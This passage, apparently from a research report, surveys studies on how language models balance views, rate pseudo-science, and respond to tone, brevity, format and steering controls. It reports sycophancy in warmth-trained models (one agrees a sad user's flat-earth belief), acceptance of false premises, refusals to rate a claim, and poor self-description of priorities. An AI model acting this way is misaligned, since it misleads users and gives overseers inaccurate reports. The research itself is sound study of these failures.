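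*Clash of Languages* (Amayuelas, Siatras et al., 2026) applied Anthropic's approach to 11 models in 16 languages. Its judging model marked 14.5 percent of 12,318 pairs as uneven, with the most problems on gender, immigration and climate change. But the result depended heavily on the judge. Three judging models given the same pairs marked between about 3 and 14 percent of them as uneven.

They also had each model write passages for a position, against it and neutrally, then measured where the neutral passages fell between the other two. Because each model was compared only with itself, its neutral passages could appear balanced even if its "for" and "against" passages were both slanted. Language accounted for 62 percent of the systematic variation in where the neutral passages fell, and the choice of model for 12 percent. However, 88 percent of the total variation came from differences between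 prompts on the same topic, in the same language and for the same model. Rewording a question about rent control may therefore change the balance of the answer more than switching to another company's model.

None of these tests directly measures due weight. That would require an independent estimate of how reliable sources divide on each question, which takes a lot of work to produce and is easy to dispute. A grader can compare two essays for even-handedness without knowing anything about housing economics, so a high score is weak evidence that a model will give the analyst a fair account of the research.

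### Epistemic diversity

Sometimes an answer leaves out alternatives that are compatible with what it includes. For example, a second proof of a theorem may teach a student something new without casting doubt on the first. *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models* (Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar, 2026) proposes measuring the range of valid answers, explanations and ways of reasoning that a model makes available.

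The measure is the share of a set of valid answers that a model gives. Mathematicians know at least 200 proofs that there are infinitely many primes, but in ten attempts the models shown in the paper's main example gave only Euclid's. Asked 100 times to write about a famous physicist, models named about 6 percent of the people on the corresponding Wikipedia list, most often Einstein.

Kirsten and colleagues distinguish accessible diversity, which ordinary prompting produces, from latent diversity, which appears when someone keeps asking for new answers and excludes the old ones. Accessible diversity was as little as 1 percent of latent diversity in some cases, so a narrow answer doesn't necessarily mean the model lacks the knowledge. For every model tested, asking for several answers at once, or for alternatives in follow-up messages, produced more valid names than repeating the original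 question. Some of the extra names were wrong, including 71 percent of those that Qwen 2.5, an older model, gave under repeated probing.

This suggests that the analyst could ask for balance and also ask, "What are three different ways to estimate the effect on construction?" Kirsten and colleagues don't recommend maximum diversity everywhere, because people often need a standard answer. They are more concerned about narrowness when someone is learning or exploring, or when millions of people receive the same few examples. The measure avoids false balance by counting only valid answers, but someone still has to decide which answers are valid, and explanations of a housing shortage are much harder to check than proofs.

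### Credibility scores for pseudo-science

A model needs some basis for deciding which views deserve space in a balanced answer. Scarso, Noronha de Almeida and Pina (2026), in *Opaque Epistemic Mediation*, found that this basis can depend on how a company deploys the model. They asked models from four companies to rate a statement's scientific reliability from 0 to 100. The statement extended accepted ideas about altruism towards relatives to an unsupported claim that migration and mixing erode the evolutionary benefits of ethnic solidarity.

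The models scored two control statements similarly, averaging 95 to 100 for a summary of natural selection and 0 to 5 for the claim that children inherit muscles their parents built through exercise. Their scores for the ethnonationalist statement differed widely. In November 2025, the standard Fast versions of xAI's Grok averaged 70 to 75, their reasoning versions 50 to 54, and all the other models 15 to 45.

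Scores for the same model also varied between the website and the API, the connection that developers use to build on a model.

| Model | Date | API | Website |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | October–early November 2025 | 25 | 33, ranging from 10 to 92 |
| Grok 4 | November 8–11, 2025 | 25 | 71 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Late November 2025 | 25 | Refused all 15 times |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | February 2026 | 75 | 5.5, with 13 zeros in 15 attempts |
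| Gemini 3 Pro | February 2026 | 15 | 36 |

Scarso and colleagues found no official documentation of the change to Grok's website in November and don't know its cause. They suggest that system prompts, safety filters, routing between models and unannounced updates can affect such scores. A user of the website could not have known that the same question had recently produced different ratings.

They consider refusal the most defensible response and regret that later versions stopped refusing. This is debatable, because a refusal may leave the reader unsure whether the claim is false or merely offensive. Claude Opus 4.6 gave the statement 15 out of 100 on the website, which at least shows the reader that it has little scientific support.

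The study tested only one pseudo-scientific statement and required models to answer with a single number and no explanation. Because the statement mixed accepted science with unsupported conclusions, a middling score could reflect an average of the two, which a model could assess separately in an ordinary conversation. The results are good evidence that a model's name doesn't determine its answer, but they don't show how often models endorse pseudo-science when they answer in prose.

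### The U.S. government as a buyer

The U.S. government has tried to use its purchasing contracts to specify how AI should present knowledge. In July 2025, President Trump signed an executive order requiring agencies to buy only language models that follow two "Unbiased AI Principles". The Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) sets out how agencies should apply them.

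The first principle, truth-seeking, requires models to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritise historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. This is close to due weight. The second, ideological neutrality, requires models to be nonpartisan and not to "manipulate responses in favor of ideological dogmas". Developers must not intentionally build in partisan judgments unless the user prompts for those judgments or can readily see them, so the analyst could still ask such a model for the case against rent control.

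The principles could lead to different answers to the question about construction. Truth-seeking favours reporting that most economists hold A. Neutrality allows this too, but a vendor worried about complaints might prefer the five-and-five answer because it looks safer. The memo sets no pass mark and doesn't specify which of the four meanings of balance applies.

The memo relies mainly on disclosure. Agencies must request a model's acceptable use policy, its model, system or data cards, user guides and a way to report violations. If they need more, they can ask for system prompts, details of content filters and results of bias tests, including tests with paired political prompts. Their contracts should also let them terminate if a vendor refuses to correct a violation. The memo expires after two years unless the office extends it.

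#### Arguments for and against

Supporters of the White House's order on "woke AI" argue that the government, as a buyer, may insist on accuracy. *President Donald J. Trump Prevents Woke AI in the Federal Government* (White House, 2025) presents the order as protection from answers that sacrifice accuracy to ideologies such as diversity, equity and inclusion. The order itself, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, says the government should hesitate to regulate models in the private market but has an obligation not to buy untruthful ones. Harrison (2025) gives some support to the concern about bias, describing a Stanford study in which both Republicans and Democrats perceived a left-leaning slant in models' discussion of contentious topics. Prompting many of the models to be more neutral also made more users trust them. However, an answer that seems slanted may still be accurate,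 and prompting for neutrality can increase trust without improving accuracy.

One objection is that the order singles out DEI, calling it one of the most "pervasive and destructive" ideologies in AI, which is itself a contested political judgment. A vendor could reasonably wonder whether agencies would enforce neutrality as strictly against a slant the administration liked. Poole-Dayan and colleagues raise a more general objection, citing a 2025 paper which argues that true political neutrality is impossible and not always desirable.

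Companies objected to how the government planned to turn the unbiased AI principles into contract terms. Palantir, Microsoft, Nvidia and others had major issues with a draft clause from the General Services Administration, which buys for many agencies, and the principles were among the points in dispute (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). The final language included some changes that industry groups had requested and was due to take effect on October 19, 2026 (Robles, 2026, *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules*). Some earlier commenters were relieved but still worried about how the clause would work in practice (Will, 2026, *'Hallelujah'*). The Pentagon issued its own guidance to support the two principles later that month (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*).

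Whatever their merits, the principles let a federal agency find out how a model handles disagreement before paying for it, while the analyst working alone with a chatbot has no such way to check.

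## Can a user change the form of an answer without changing its substance?

OpenAI tells ChatGPT users that its menus for warmth, enthusiasm, formatting and emoji let them "keep the same capabilities, but adjust the vibe". This promise is about what the model can do, so it doesn't guarantee that a patient who asks for a friendlier tone will get the same medical information in kinder words.

### Warmth

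The best evidence on tone comes from *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, *Nature*, 2026). The researchers had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 replies from real ChatGPT conversations in a warmer style without changing the facts. They told it to use reassurance, informal language and validation of the user's feelings, in instructions that appear in the preprint *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025). They then trained five models on the rewritten replies, from the small Llama 8B to GPT-4o, and compared each with its original version.

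| Test | Average rise in wrong answers |
|---|---|
| Medical exam questions | 8.6 points |
| Common falsehoods | 8.4 points |
| Conspiracy theories and disinformation | 5.4 points |
| General trivia | 4.9 points |

After adjusting for differences between models and tests, the average rise was 7.43 percentage points. The abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, which is above the average for any of the four tests and probably describes particular models and conditions. The gap between warm and original models reached 11 points when users stated a false belief, and 12.1 points when they also expressed emotion. In the paper's example, a user who feels down thinks the Earth is flat, and the warm model offers sympathy and agrees.

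Two checks suggest that warmth itself caused the effect. The warm models wrote shorter replies, but adjusting for length reduced the effect only to 6.99 points. Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on replies rewritten in a cold, direct style, and the error rates of these cold models ranged from 3 points higher to 13 points lower than those of the original models.

The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of general knowledge and arithmetic, except for Llama 8B, which lost 8.6 points on one test. OpenAI's statement about capabilities could therefore be true of a warm model that gives patients wrong answers more often than the original does.

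#### Asking for warmth instead of training for it

A menu setting probably works by adding an instruction to the model's input, not by retraining the model. Ibrahim and colleagues also tested this method by putting warmth instructions in the system prompts of three models. Accuracy again tended to fall, but by less than with retraining, and not consistently. The largest losses, 14 points for Qwen 32B and 12 for Llama 70B, occurred when users stated a false belief.

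Those instructions asked for much more than ChatGPT's menu, which OpenAI describes as making the model sound "more sincere and kind". The models are also old. The results make it plausible that the menu slightly reduces accuracy, especially for upset or mistaken users, but they don't measure that effect. If OpenAI also trains its models to respond to the menu, the larger accuracy losses from training are more relevant.

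A tone instruction can also change more of the style than the user intended. In *Revealing Side Effects of Using Style Features on Conversational Agents*, Cho, Yuan and colleagues (2026) asked eight models for one style at a time, kept the replies about the same length, and had an AI judge compare them with neutral replies. In everyday conversation, six of the eight models sounded noticeably less professional when asked to be friendly. The judge found Llama 3.1 8B's friendly replies more professional than its neutral ones only 37.6 percent of the time, where 50 percent would mean no effect. The study did not measure accuracy, but its results are a reason to doubt that a warmth menu changes only warmth.

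### Brevity

ChatGPT has a base style called "efficient" for shorter, more direct responses, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT gets tone controls*.

*Phare* (Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from the testing company Giskard, tested 17 models on questions drawn from satirical news stories. One question was which country planned to send elite units to protect French institutions after an election. No country had such a plan, but one answer named Italy and described a confidential agreement. When told to answer briefly, 11 of the 17 models did significantly worse at resisting such false premises, with drops of up to 20 percent. GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet were among the 11, while GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.3 70B showed no significant change.

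Dora (2025), in *Good answers are not necessarily factual answers*, gives Giskard's explanation that a short answer has no room to acknowledge the false premise, explain the error and provide accurate information. This is probably only part of the reason, since "No country has such a plan" takes six words. *CREPE* (2022), a collection of questions with false premises, points to another reason, which is that such questions have no direct answer, only a correction. A request for "a few words" may suggest to the model that the user wants a name or a number, and answering with any name accepts the premise.

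Newer models may still have this weakness. Giskard's *Phare LLM benchmark V2* (2025) included models that reason before answering, such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. These models were better at refuting false claims that users stated outright, but no better when the question contained a subtle false premise. Giskard didn't report new figures for brief answers, so the 20 percent drop may not apply to 2026 models.

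#### When shorter answers are more accurate

On ordinary factual questions, shorter answers can be more accurate. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, had GPT-4o write biographies of 183 people at different lengths. About 94.5 percent of the claims were true at 100 words, 92.2 percent at 200 and 90.5 percent at 500. Accuracy fell mainly because the model used its most reliable facts first and then had to add less reliable details.

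A longer answer still contains more true claims. If the 100-word biography makes 20 claims and the 500-word one makes 100, the short one has about 19 true claims and 1 false one, and the long one has about 90 true and 10 false. A user who chooses a length is therefore partly choosing how to trade error against ignorance.

Hakim (2026), in *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models*, found that asking large models for brief answers raised their accuracy by 26 points. But this gain was on 115 of 1,485 problems, which Hakim had selected because large models did worse on them than small ones. Almost any change of prompt might improve results on problems selected this way, so the gain is weaker evidence for brevity than it looks. Both large and small models were less accurate when they gave answers with no working at all.

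### Lists, JSON and other fixed formats

Developers often make models answer in JSON, a format of labelled fields that other software can read. Chat products use Markdown, a simpler system of marks for headings and lists. A 2024 study by Zhi Rui Tam and colleagues reported that such formats cause large losses in reasoning performance, and researchers have disputed the effect since. *Capacity, Not Format* (Fan, 2026) cites a later analysis by Yuan and colleagues that found no causal effect in 43 of 48 scenarios and suggested that the earlier results were confounded.

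Some of the loss under JSON could come from the prompt, since instructions for JSON are usually longer and more complicated than "think step by step". Fan tested this with a prose prompt that asked for the same information as the JSON prompt. On hard maths problems, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 88.7 percent with a simple prompt, 80.7 percent with the detailed prose prompt and 52.5 percent with JSON, so prompt length explained only a small part of the loss. In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) added examples and descriptions of the format to the prompts, but most of the loss in open-weight models remained.

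Haiku's 36-point drop is still a poor guide to everyday use. Much of it occurred because the model reached its length limit before finishing, and Fan's format required many fields. Lee and colleagues used a simpler format and found that the same model lost no accuracy on maths. Their Markdown results are the closest to a chat product's formatting menu. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, when models without hidden reasoning had to put their reasoning and answer under set headings.

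| Model | Science | Maths | Logic puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | −3.7 | −4.2 | −5.8 |
| GPT-5 nano | −2.5 | +0.3 | −14.7 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | −1.7 | −0.6 | +7.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.0 | +0.9 | −0.3 |

The newer closed models lost little or no accuracy, and one improved on logic puzzles. Format requirements may still reduce accuracy on harder problems. Fan found that JSON made no difference to Claude Sonnet 4.6 on the hard maths set, but Claude Opus 4.7 fell from 96.2 to 91.0 percent on competition problems, a difference of only 7 problems out of 133.

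#### Does reasoning first help?

On problems with a right answer, reasoning before formatting prevents most of the accuracy loss that formatting causes. In tests by Lee and colleagues, hidden working notes nearly eliminated this loss for open-weight models. When Fan let models solve a problem freely and then convert the solution to JSON, Claude Haiku 4.5 recovered about 80 percent of its lost accuracy. The leading models of 2026 usually reason first, which should protect them, though several lost little accuracy to formatting anyway.

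Results differed for writing tasks, in which Lee and colleagues asked models to use LaTeX, a markup language for documents, and had an AI judge score the quality. GPT-5 nano's score fell by 4.8 points without hidden reasoning and by 7.9 points with it. Most of the drop remained when the judge saw the text without its markup. A patient's question about ferritin is closer to a writing task than to a maths problem, because part of the difficulty is choosing what to include. A warning in the model's hidden reasoning helps the patient only if it also appears in the answer.

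#### How earlier text affects later text

Format can also matter because a model generates each word from the text before it. After an answer opens with "Yes", a supporting explanation is more likely than a retraction. Lee and colleagues saw a similar problem in logic puzzles, where the model Nemotron 3 Nano often started filling in a table before it had worked through the clues. Its early entries caused further mistakes. Asking for JSON improved its score because the format had a field for reasoning.

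Early mistakes don't always spread, however. Zhao and colleagues changed a fact in the first sentence of each biography, such as a birth date, and had GPT-4o continue. About 91 percent of the later claims were true with or without the change. A wrong birth date has little bearing on someone's career. Medical advice is often more like a logic puzzle, where a wrong entry affects every later step, because the treatment depends on the diagnosis.

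### One question in three formats

Suppose the patient asks, "How much iron should I cut from my diet to lower my ferritin?" The patient is assuming that dietary iron is the cause of the high ferritin. These invented answers show what can be lost in each format.

| Format | Answer | What disappears |
|---|---|---|
| Paragraph | "Possibly none. Raised ferritin often comes from inflammation, and then eating less iron won't treat the cause. If your transferrin saturation is also high, you may have an iron disorder, so ask about that test before changing your diet." | |
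| List | "Common cause: inflammation. Possible cause: iron disorder. Test: transferrin saturation. Diet: less iron if needed." | How the test result bears on the cause, and the advice to ask about it first |
| A few words | "Limit red meat and avoid iron supplements." | The correction of the patient's assumption |

Every item in the list is reasonable, but the patient can't tell what the test is for. Words such as "if", "because" and "so" connect the claims in the paragraph, and short list items tend to omit them. OpenAI's example of its formatting menu has a small instance of this. In the prose version, the advice is to research a company "so you can speak specifically about why the role fits". The list version has "Company: mission, product, recent news", which gives more detail about what to research but no reason to do it.

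A bullet can still include a condition, such as "If transferrin saturation is high, an iron disorder is more likely." A short answer could also keep the correction, for example "Perhaps none; find the cause first." A user who wants brevity could ask for a short answer that still corrects mistakes and keeps any condition that affects what to do.

### Effects on what readers believe

Form can also change how much people believe an answer without changing its accuracy. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* found that longer explanations increased people's confidence even when they were no more accurate. A brief answer may therefore have one advantage for the patient, since a mistake in it could be less convincing.

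Not every experiment has found an effect of length. In *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), neither the length nor the readability of a chatbot's answers predicted how far people's confidence shifted. But this is weak evidence against an effect, because length and readability changed along with the answers' warmth and personalization, and the analysis could not separate these influences.

The evidence on visual cues is clearer. In Li and Aral's experiment, reference links raised trust even though the wording of each answer stayed the same. Łajewska and Balog likewise found that people's trust did not always match an answer's objective quality. A setting that makes answers look more thorough could make readers more confident without improving the answers.

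### Which settings look safe, and how to test them

Fewer emoji and less warmth seem harmless. None of these studies tested emoji, but removing them loses little information, and models trained to be cold were about as accurate as the original models or better. Fewer lists should also be safe for most questions. More lists work well for things to pack or steps to follow, but are riskier for advice that depends on a condition. Brevity and extra warmth most need testing, particularly for medical questions and for users who are upset or mistaken.

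A company could test a setting the same way as a custom instruction, by comparing answers with and without it and counting false claims, uncorrected premises and missing warnings. Standard benchmarks aren't enough, since the warm models in the *Nature* study did well on them. User ratings aren't enough either, since Giskard found almost no link between a model's popularity in head-to-head comparisons and its resistance to misinformation.

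If a setting raised the error rate from 10 to 15 percent, a company would need to test about 680 answers with the setting and 680 without it to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level. Testing all 81 combinations of ChatGPT's four menus at that size would take about 55,000 answers, which is practical for a company that can generate and score them automatically. The company would also need to show people some of the answers and compare their confidence with the answers' accuracy, because a setting could make readers too confident without changing any facts.

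## What would better controls look like?

ChatGPT's menus adjust tone and layout. At the end of their 2025 paper, Clark and colleagues proposed controls for how an assistant sources, qualifies and balances what it tells people. The proposal has four parts:

- Structured settings for preferences such as citation requirements, uncertainty and range of viewpoints. They would persist across sessions, and users could change them at any time.
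- Annotations that show where a preference affected an answer.
- Personalization that learns from a user's behaviour and suggests changes to the settings, while leaving the user in control.
- Guidance, with examples, on what a user gives up by choosing one setting over another.

Clark and colleagues did not build or test any of these controls. They thought companies could add them to existing products "with minimal disruption to current workflows", which is plausible for the menus themselves. But if a switch labelled "peer-reviewed sources only" just adds a sentence to the model's input, it has the same weaknesses as a sentence the medical researcher types.

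### What software can enforce

A company can use ordinary software to enforce preferences about steps such as searching or formatting, whatever the model generates. For preferences about what the text says, the company can only instruct the model and check the result.

A list of permitted sites is easy to enforce. The search tool discards results from other sites before they reach the model. Because a model can also cite a paper from memory, the software must then delete any link that did not come from the permitted results. The answer then can't link to an excluded site, though it can still repeat a claim the model learned from one in training. The list also doesn't control quality, since a medical journal's website carries letters and editorials as well as trials. The medical researcher would do better to filter by document type, as recorded in a bibliographic database.

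Software can also enforce the format of an answer. In structured output, a developer defines a fixed set of fields, such as "claim", "sources" and "confidence". As the model generates text, the software blocks any piece that would break the format by setting its probability to zero. A completed answer therefore always has a confidence field with a permitted value, but this process does not ensure that the value is accurate.

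Forcing a model's answer into a fixed format can hide doubt. Suppose that when the model fills in the confidence field, it gives a probability of 0.3 to "very likely", 0.2 to "likely" and 0.5 to phrases such as "it depends on the city", which the format doesn't allow. The software removes those phrases and rescales the rest, so "very likely" rises to 0.6 and "likely" to 0.4. The policy analyst gets a definite rating, although the model would have generated a qualification half the time without the restriction. The format therefore needs an option such as "cannot rate", with room for a reason.

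Filters and required formats can't ensure that an answer is balanced. If software rejected any answer that left an "opposing evidence" field empty, the model would have to overstate a weak study or make something up whenever there was no serious opposing evidence. A company can only ask the model for balance and have a person or another model check for it.

### One request in five fields

Suppose the analyst replaces "Cite reputable sources and be balanced" with five fields.

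| Field | The analyst's choice | How the system carries it out | How to verify it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source types | Peer-reviewed papers and government data | The search tool filters by document type, and software deletes other links | Look up each source in a bibliographic database |
| Sources per claim | At least two | The format requires two different links for each claim | Count the links, then read the cited passages |
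| Confidence scale | Seven fixed phrases with percentages | The format accepts only those phrases or "cannot rate" | Compare many past ratings with what proved true |
| Abstention threshold | 55 percent | Software withholds claims that score lower | Read the list of withheld claims, and test the scores on questions with known answers |
| Rule for balance | Due weight for facts, equal space for values | The prompt asks for it | Compare the answer with an independent review of the research |

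Software can fully enforce the filter on source types if the database classifies documents correctly. The two-source rule is weaker than it looks, because the model decides what counts as one claim and can join two claims, each with only one source, in a sentence that has two links. Two papers may also rely on the same data, in which case the second adds little evidence.

The confidence phrase and the threshold both need a well-calibrated score, which the company would have to fit on housing questions with known answers. Under the threshold formula, setting the threshold at 55 percent means treating a wrong claim as about 1.2 times as bad as a right one is good. The field for balance is still only an instruction, but it states the rule, so a reviewer knows what to check.

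An answer about whether rent control reduces the supply of rental housing might look like this. The findings are invented, and letters stand in for real papers.

| Claim | Confidence | Sources |
|---|---|---|
| Some owners of rent-controlled buildings take flats off the rental market. | Very likely (80–95%) | Paper A, Paper B |
| Rent caps that cover new buildings reduce construction. | Likely (55–80%) | Paper C, city permit data |
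| Withheld: the effect on construction when new buildings are exempt | Below the threshold | Papers D and E disagree |

*Weight of evidence:* Seven of the eight studies found report a smaller supply, and one reports no change.

*Should the city cap rents?* Caps give current tenants more security. They may leave future tenants with fewer homes to choose from.

A council member could trace each claim and see which questions remain open. The software guarantees that each stated claim has two links and a permitted phrase, but it doesn't establish that Paper B supports the claim next to it. "Seven of the eight" also counts only the studies that the search tool found. The table leaves out the reasoning that connects the claims, so the analyst might want a paragraph of prose above it. Letting the model reason before the software imposes the format should limit any loss of accuracy.

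### Scales that experts already use

A company could take the confidence phrases from an existing scale. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), a United Nations body that assesses climate research, has a fixed scale of likelihood. U.S. intelligence agencies have another in Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203), which sets standards for their analysis.

| IPCC phrase | Probability | ICD 203 phrase | Probability |
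|---|---|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% | Almost certain | 95–99% |
| Very likely | 90–100% | Very likely | 80–95% |
| Likely | 66–100% | Likely | 55–80% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% | Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% | Unlikely | 20–45% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% | Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% | Almost no chance | 1–5% |

The same word has different meanings on the two scales. A 60 percent chance is "likely" on the intelligence analysts' scale but not on the IPCC's. The IPCC's ranges also overlap, so a 95 percent chance is both "likely" and "very likely". A model has probably learned from both kinds of report, and an instruction to "use standard probability terms" wouldn't specify which scale to use. The analyst's example uses the ICD 203 ranges, whose boundaries allow a threshold of exactly 55 percent. A threshold of 70 percent would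 fall inside the "likely" range, so the word alone wouldn't show whether a claim had met it.

GRADE, a scale that many medical guideline panels use, rates the certainty of a body of evidence as high, moderate, low or very low. Evidence from randomized trials starts at high, and evidence from observational studies usually starts at low. Reviewers lower the rating for risk of bias, inconsistent results, indirect evidence, imprecision or likely publication bias. They can raise it for reasons such as a very large effect.

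A GRADE rating describes the certainty of research on a question, not the odds in one person's case. Good studies might establish with high certainty that a third of people with raised ferritin have an iron disorder. A patient with that result would then have a one-in-three chance of the disorder, supported by high-certainty evidence. A single field called "confidence" would not distinguish the patient's odds from the certainty of the evidence. The IPCC rates confidence in a finding on a separate five-level scale, based on the amount and quality of evidence and how far it agrees. Under ICD 203, analysts should not put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence.

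#### How readers interpret the phrases

Publishing a scale doesn't ensure that readers apply it. In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change* (2009), David Budescu, Stephen Broomell and Han-Hui Por asked 223 volunteers to read sentences from an IPCC report and estimate the probability each uncertainty phrase conveyed. Their estimates differed substantially from the IPCC's definitions, even when the volunteers had those definitions available.

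*The Interpretation of IPCC Probabilistic Statements around the World* (Budescu et al., 2014) repeated the work in 24 countries and 17 languages. People generally placed the phrases closer to 50 percent than the IPCC intended, reading "very likely" as a lower probability and "very unlikely" as a higher one. Printing the numerical range beside each phrase brought their interpretations closer to the definitions.

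An assistant should therefore print the range with the phrase every time, as in "very likely (80–95%)", and not rely on a key in the settings page. These experiments tested only how people read the phrases, not whether a model assigns them correctly. Adding a range could make a badly calibrated rating more convincing.

### Marking the parts of an answer that need checking

*U-Lens* (Mei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is one of the closest existing systems to the annotations that Clark and colleagues proposed. It marks doubtful passages in a long answer, from a single date to a pair of sentences that seem to conflict. For factual passages, a small statistical model uses signals recorded during generation to estimate the probability that evidence supports the text. The priority for checking is 1 minus that probability. A panel ranks the passages, and a card for each one explains what might be wrong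 and suggests how to check it.

Users can set how high a passage's priority must be before they see a warning about it, choose how much detail the cards give, and state how well they know the subject. Unlike the analyst's abstention threshold, the priority threshold doesn't remove any claims.

In a test, 18 participants each had to verify an AI answer before passing it to a teammate, and they could make only five checks. They did this once with U-Lens and once with simple labels that rated the support for each sentence as low, medium or high.

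| Average result | U-Lens | Sentence labels |
|---|---|---|
| Time for the task | 22.3 minutes | 28.8 minutes |
| Checks spent on passages without an error | 0.13 of 5 | 1.75 of 5 |
| Correct judgments about the checked passages | 72.5% | 62.5% |

The differences in time and wasted checks were statistically significant, but the difference in correct judgments was not. U-Lens helped people decide where to look, but the study was too small to show whether it also helped them judge correctly.

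The benefit may shrink with better models. Mei and colleagues used answers from Qwen3-8B, a small model, and left out those that were nearly flawless. Suppose a tool marks 80 percent of wrong claims and 10 percent of right ones. If 30 of 100 claims are wrong, it marks 24 wrong claims and 7 right ones, so 77 percent of the marked claims are wrong. If only 5 are wrong, it marks 4 wrong claims and 9 or 10 right ones, so only about 30 percent of the marked claims are wrong. People might then learn to ignore the tool.

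Marks can also make readers less careful with unmarked text. Some participants worried that they would overlook errors there, and one said there was "no way" they would verify a sentence that U-Lens hadn't marked. A patient using such a tool might assume that an unmarked sentence is safe. Six participants also said that moving between marked passages could fragment their reading.

The right amount of detail is also unclear. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) sets up a comparison between showing uncertainty for a whole answer, for each reasoning step and for each token (a word or piece of a word). It argues that finer detail may give readers more information but could overwhelm them. In the U-Lens study, 8 of the 18 participants found that the cards gave too much information or were repetitive.

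U-Lens marks doubt, but Clark and colleagues also wanted annotations to show what a preference had changed. The safest source for these is the software's own log, which can support an annotation such as "Removed 14 search results that were not peer-reviewed" because it records what the search tool did. An annotation such as "I gave more weight to stronger studies" is less reliable because the model generates it, and models have described their own priorities poorly in tests.

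### Menus that add to the prompt

Several research teams have built controls that change the prompt. *Dynamic Prompt Middleware* (2024) compares two kinds of menu for people who want an AI to explain something, one with the same options for every question and one with options that a model generates for each question. With either menu, the software adds the user's choices to the prompt and generates a new answer.

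Sixteen people tried both the generated menus and the fixed menu. They rated the generated menus more effective for controlling the answers (6.44 against 5.81 out of 7) and felt less need for further control when using them. But the fixed menu did better on one task, explaining a piece of Python code. Participants also strongly agreed that their needs changed with the task and with their own expertise, which counts against relying only on settings that people choose once. The study didn't compare the menus with a plain chatbot, so it can't show that either was better than typing.

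Microsoft's *Promptions helps make AI prompting more precise with dynamic UI controls* announces an open-source version for developers and suggests education and medicine as possible uses. With such controls, a patient could choose "explain the uncertainty" without having to think of the phrase, though the choice would still be a request to the model.

*From Words to Widgets for Controllable LLM Generation* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that finds preferences in an ordinary-language prompt and turns them into controls. "Funny" becomes a slider, "3 paragraphs" becomes a number the user can raise or lower, and "add a table" becomes a switch. The system then adjusts the probabilities of the next words according to the settings. Users can also hover over a control to highlight the text it influenced, which comes close to the annotations Clark and colleagues had in mind.

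Twelve participants tried to reproduce target texts, each defined by four preferences. On average, they met 3.61 of the four preferences with the controls and 3.31 with prompts alone. They also felt more in control than with prompts alone, and 11 of the 12 described times when they couldn't express in words the degree they wanted. One participant who had asked for a shorter text said, "I wanted 50%, but it compressed to 20%."

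Eight of the 12 participants still often preferred plain prompts for simple, well-defined tasks, and five typed what they wanted into the prompt when no control covered it. Sliders also took some practice, since a participant had to try the maximum before the middle of the scale meant anything. The targets were properties such as audience, tone and format. A slider for "how well supported" would be much harder to judge, because the user can't see the evidence in the wording.

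### Sliders that change the model's internal state

Some systems bypass the prompt. As a model generates text, it represents the text so far in long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers can find a direction in these numbers that corresponds to a property such as formality, then shift the activations along it to make the text more or less formal.

In *DimSteer*, Mallavarapu and Gu (2026) use this method to suggest controls the user never asked for. The system generates 30 answers to the same prompt and finds up to three directions in which their activations vary most. Another model compares the answers at each end of a direction and gives it a label, such as "Formality" or "Urgency". Moving a slider then changes the activations by this formula:

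h′ = h + ‖h‖ (α₁v₁ + α₂v₂ + …)

Here h is the vector of activations at one layer of the model, ‖h‖ is its length, each v is a direction with length 1, and each α is the position of a slider between −1.5 and 1.5. When only one slider is in use, setting it to 0.5 adds a vector half as long as h. At either end of the scale, the added vector is one and a half times as long as h, which drastically changes the model's internal state.

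Sixteen participants revised drafts with the sliders and with ordinary prompts. The median effort rating was 6 out of 7 with prompts and 2 with the sliders, while the median rating for perceived success was 6 with both. All the participants wanted to adjust the properties the sliders offered, but 15 disagreed that they would have thought to ask for the same changes. This is good evidence that a visible control can help people who don't know what to request, at least for style.

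Participants agreed only weakly that a slider changed just what its label described, with a median rating of 4.5 out of 7. Overall, 11 preferred the sliders and 5 preferred prompts, a split that could easily have arisen by chance. In interviews, participants wanted both.

These side effects matter more for evidence than for style. If a formality slider also makes a party invitation less cheerful, the writer can see the change and undo it. But when a "certainty" slider turns "probably inflammation" into "inflammation", the claim has changed without new evidence, and the patient may not know that the first version was better. The method also finds only properties that vary between answers, so if none of the 30 answers mentions study design, there will be no slider for it.

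*Steerable Chatbots* (2025) compares three ways to set such a push: a slider, a calibration step in which people choose between pairs of answers, and a system that learns from their messages. Fourteen people planned gifts, trips and meals using these methods or prompts alone. The chatbot's answers matched people's stated preferences best after calibration (a correlation of 0.59), then with the slider (0.46). The correlations for learning from messages (0.26) and prompts alone (0.11) were not statistically significant.

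A closer match did not make people significantly more satisfied or give them a greater sense of control. They also differed on which design they were most likely to use again, with six favouring the slider, five the system that learned and three the calibration step. One person's calibration mistakenly settled on budget gifts, so they had to keep asking for luxury ones. Someone shopping for a gift will notice this mistake at once, but a patient may not notice that a system was calibrated to be less cautious than it should be.

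### Asking the user, or learning from behaviour

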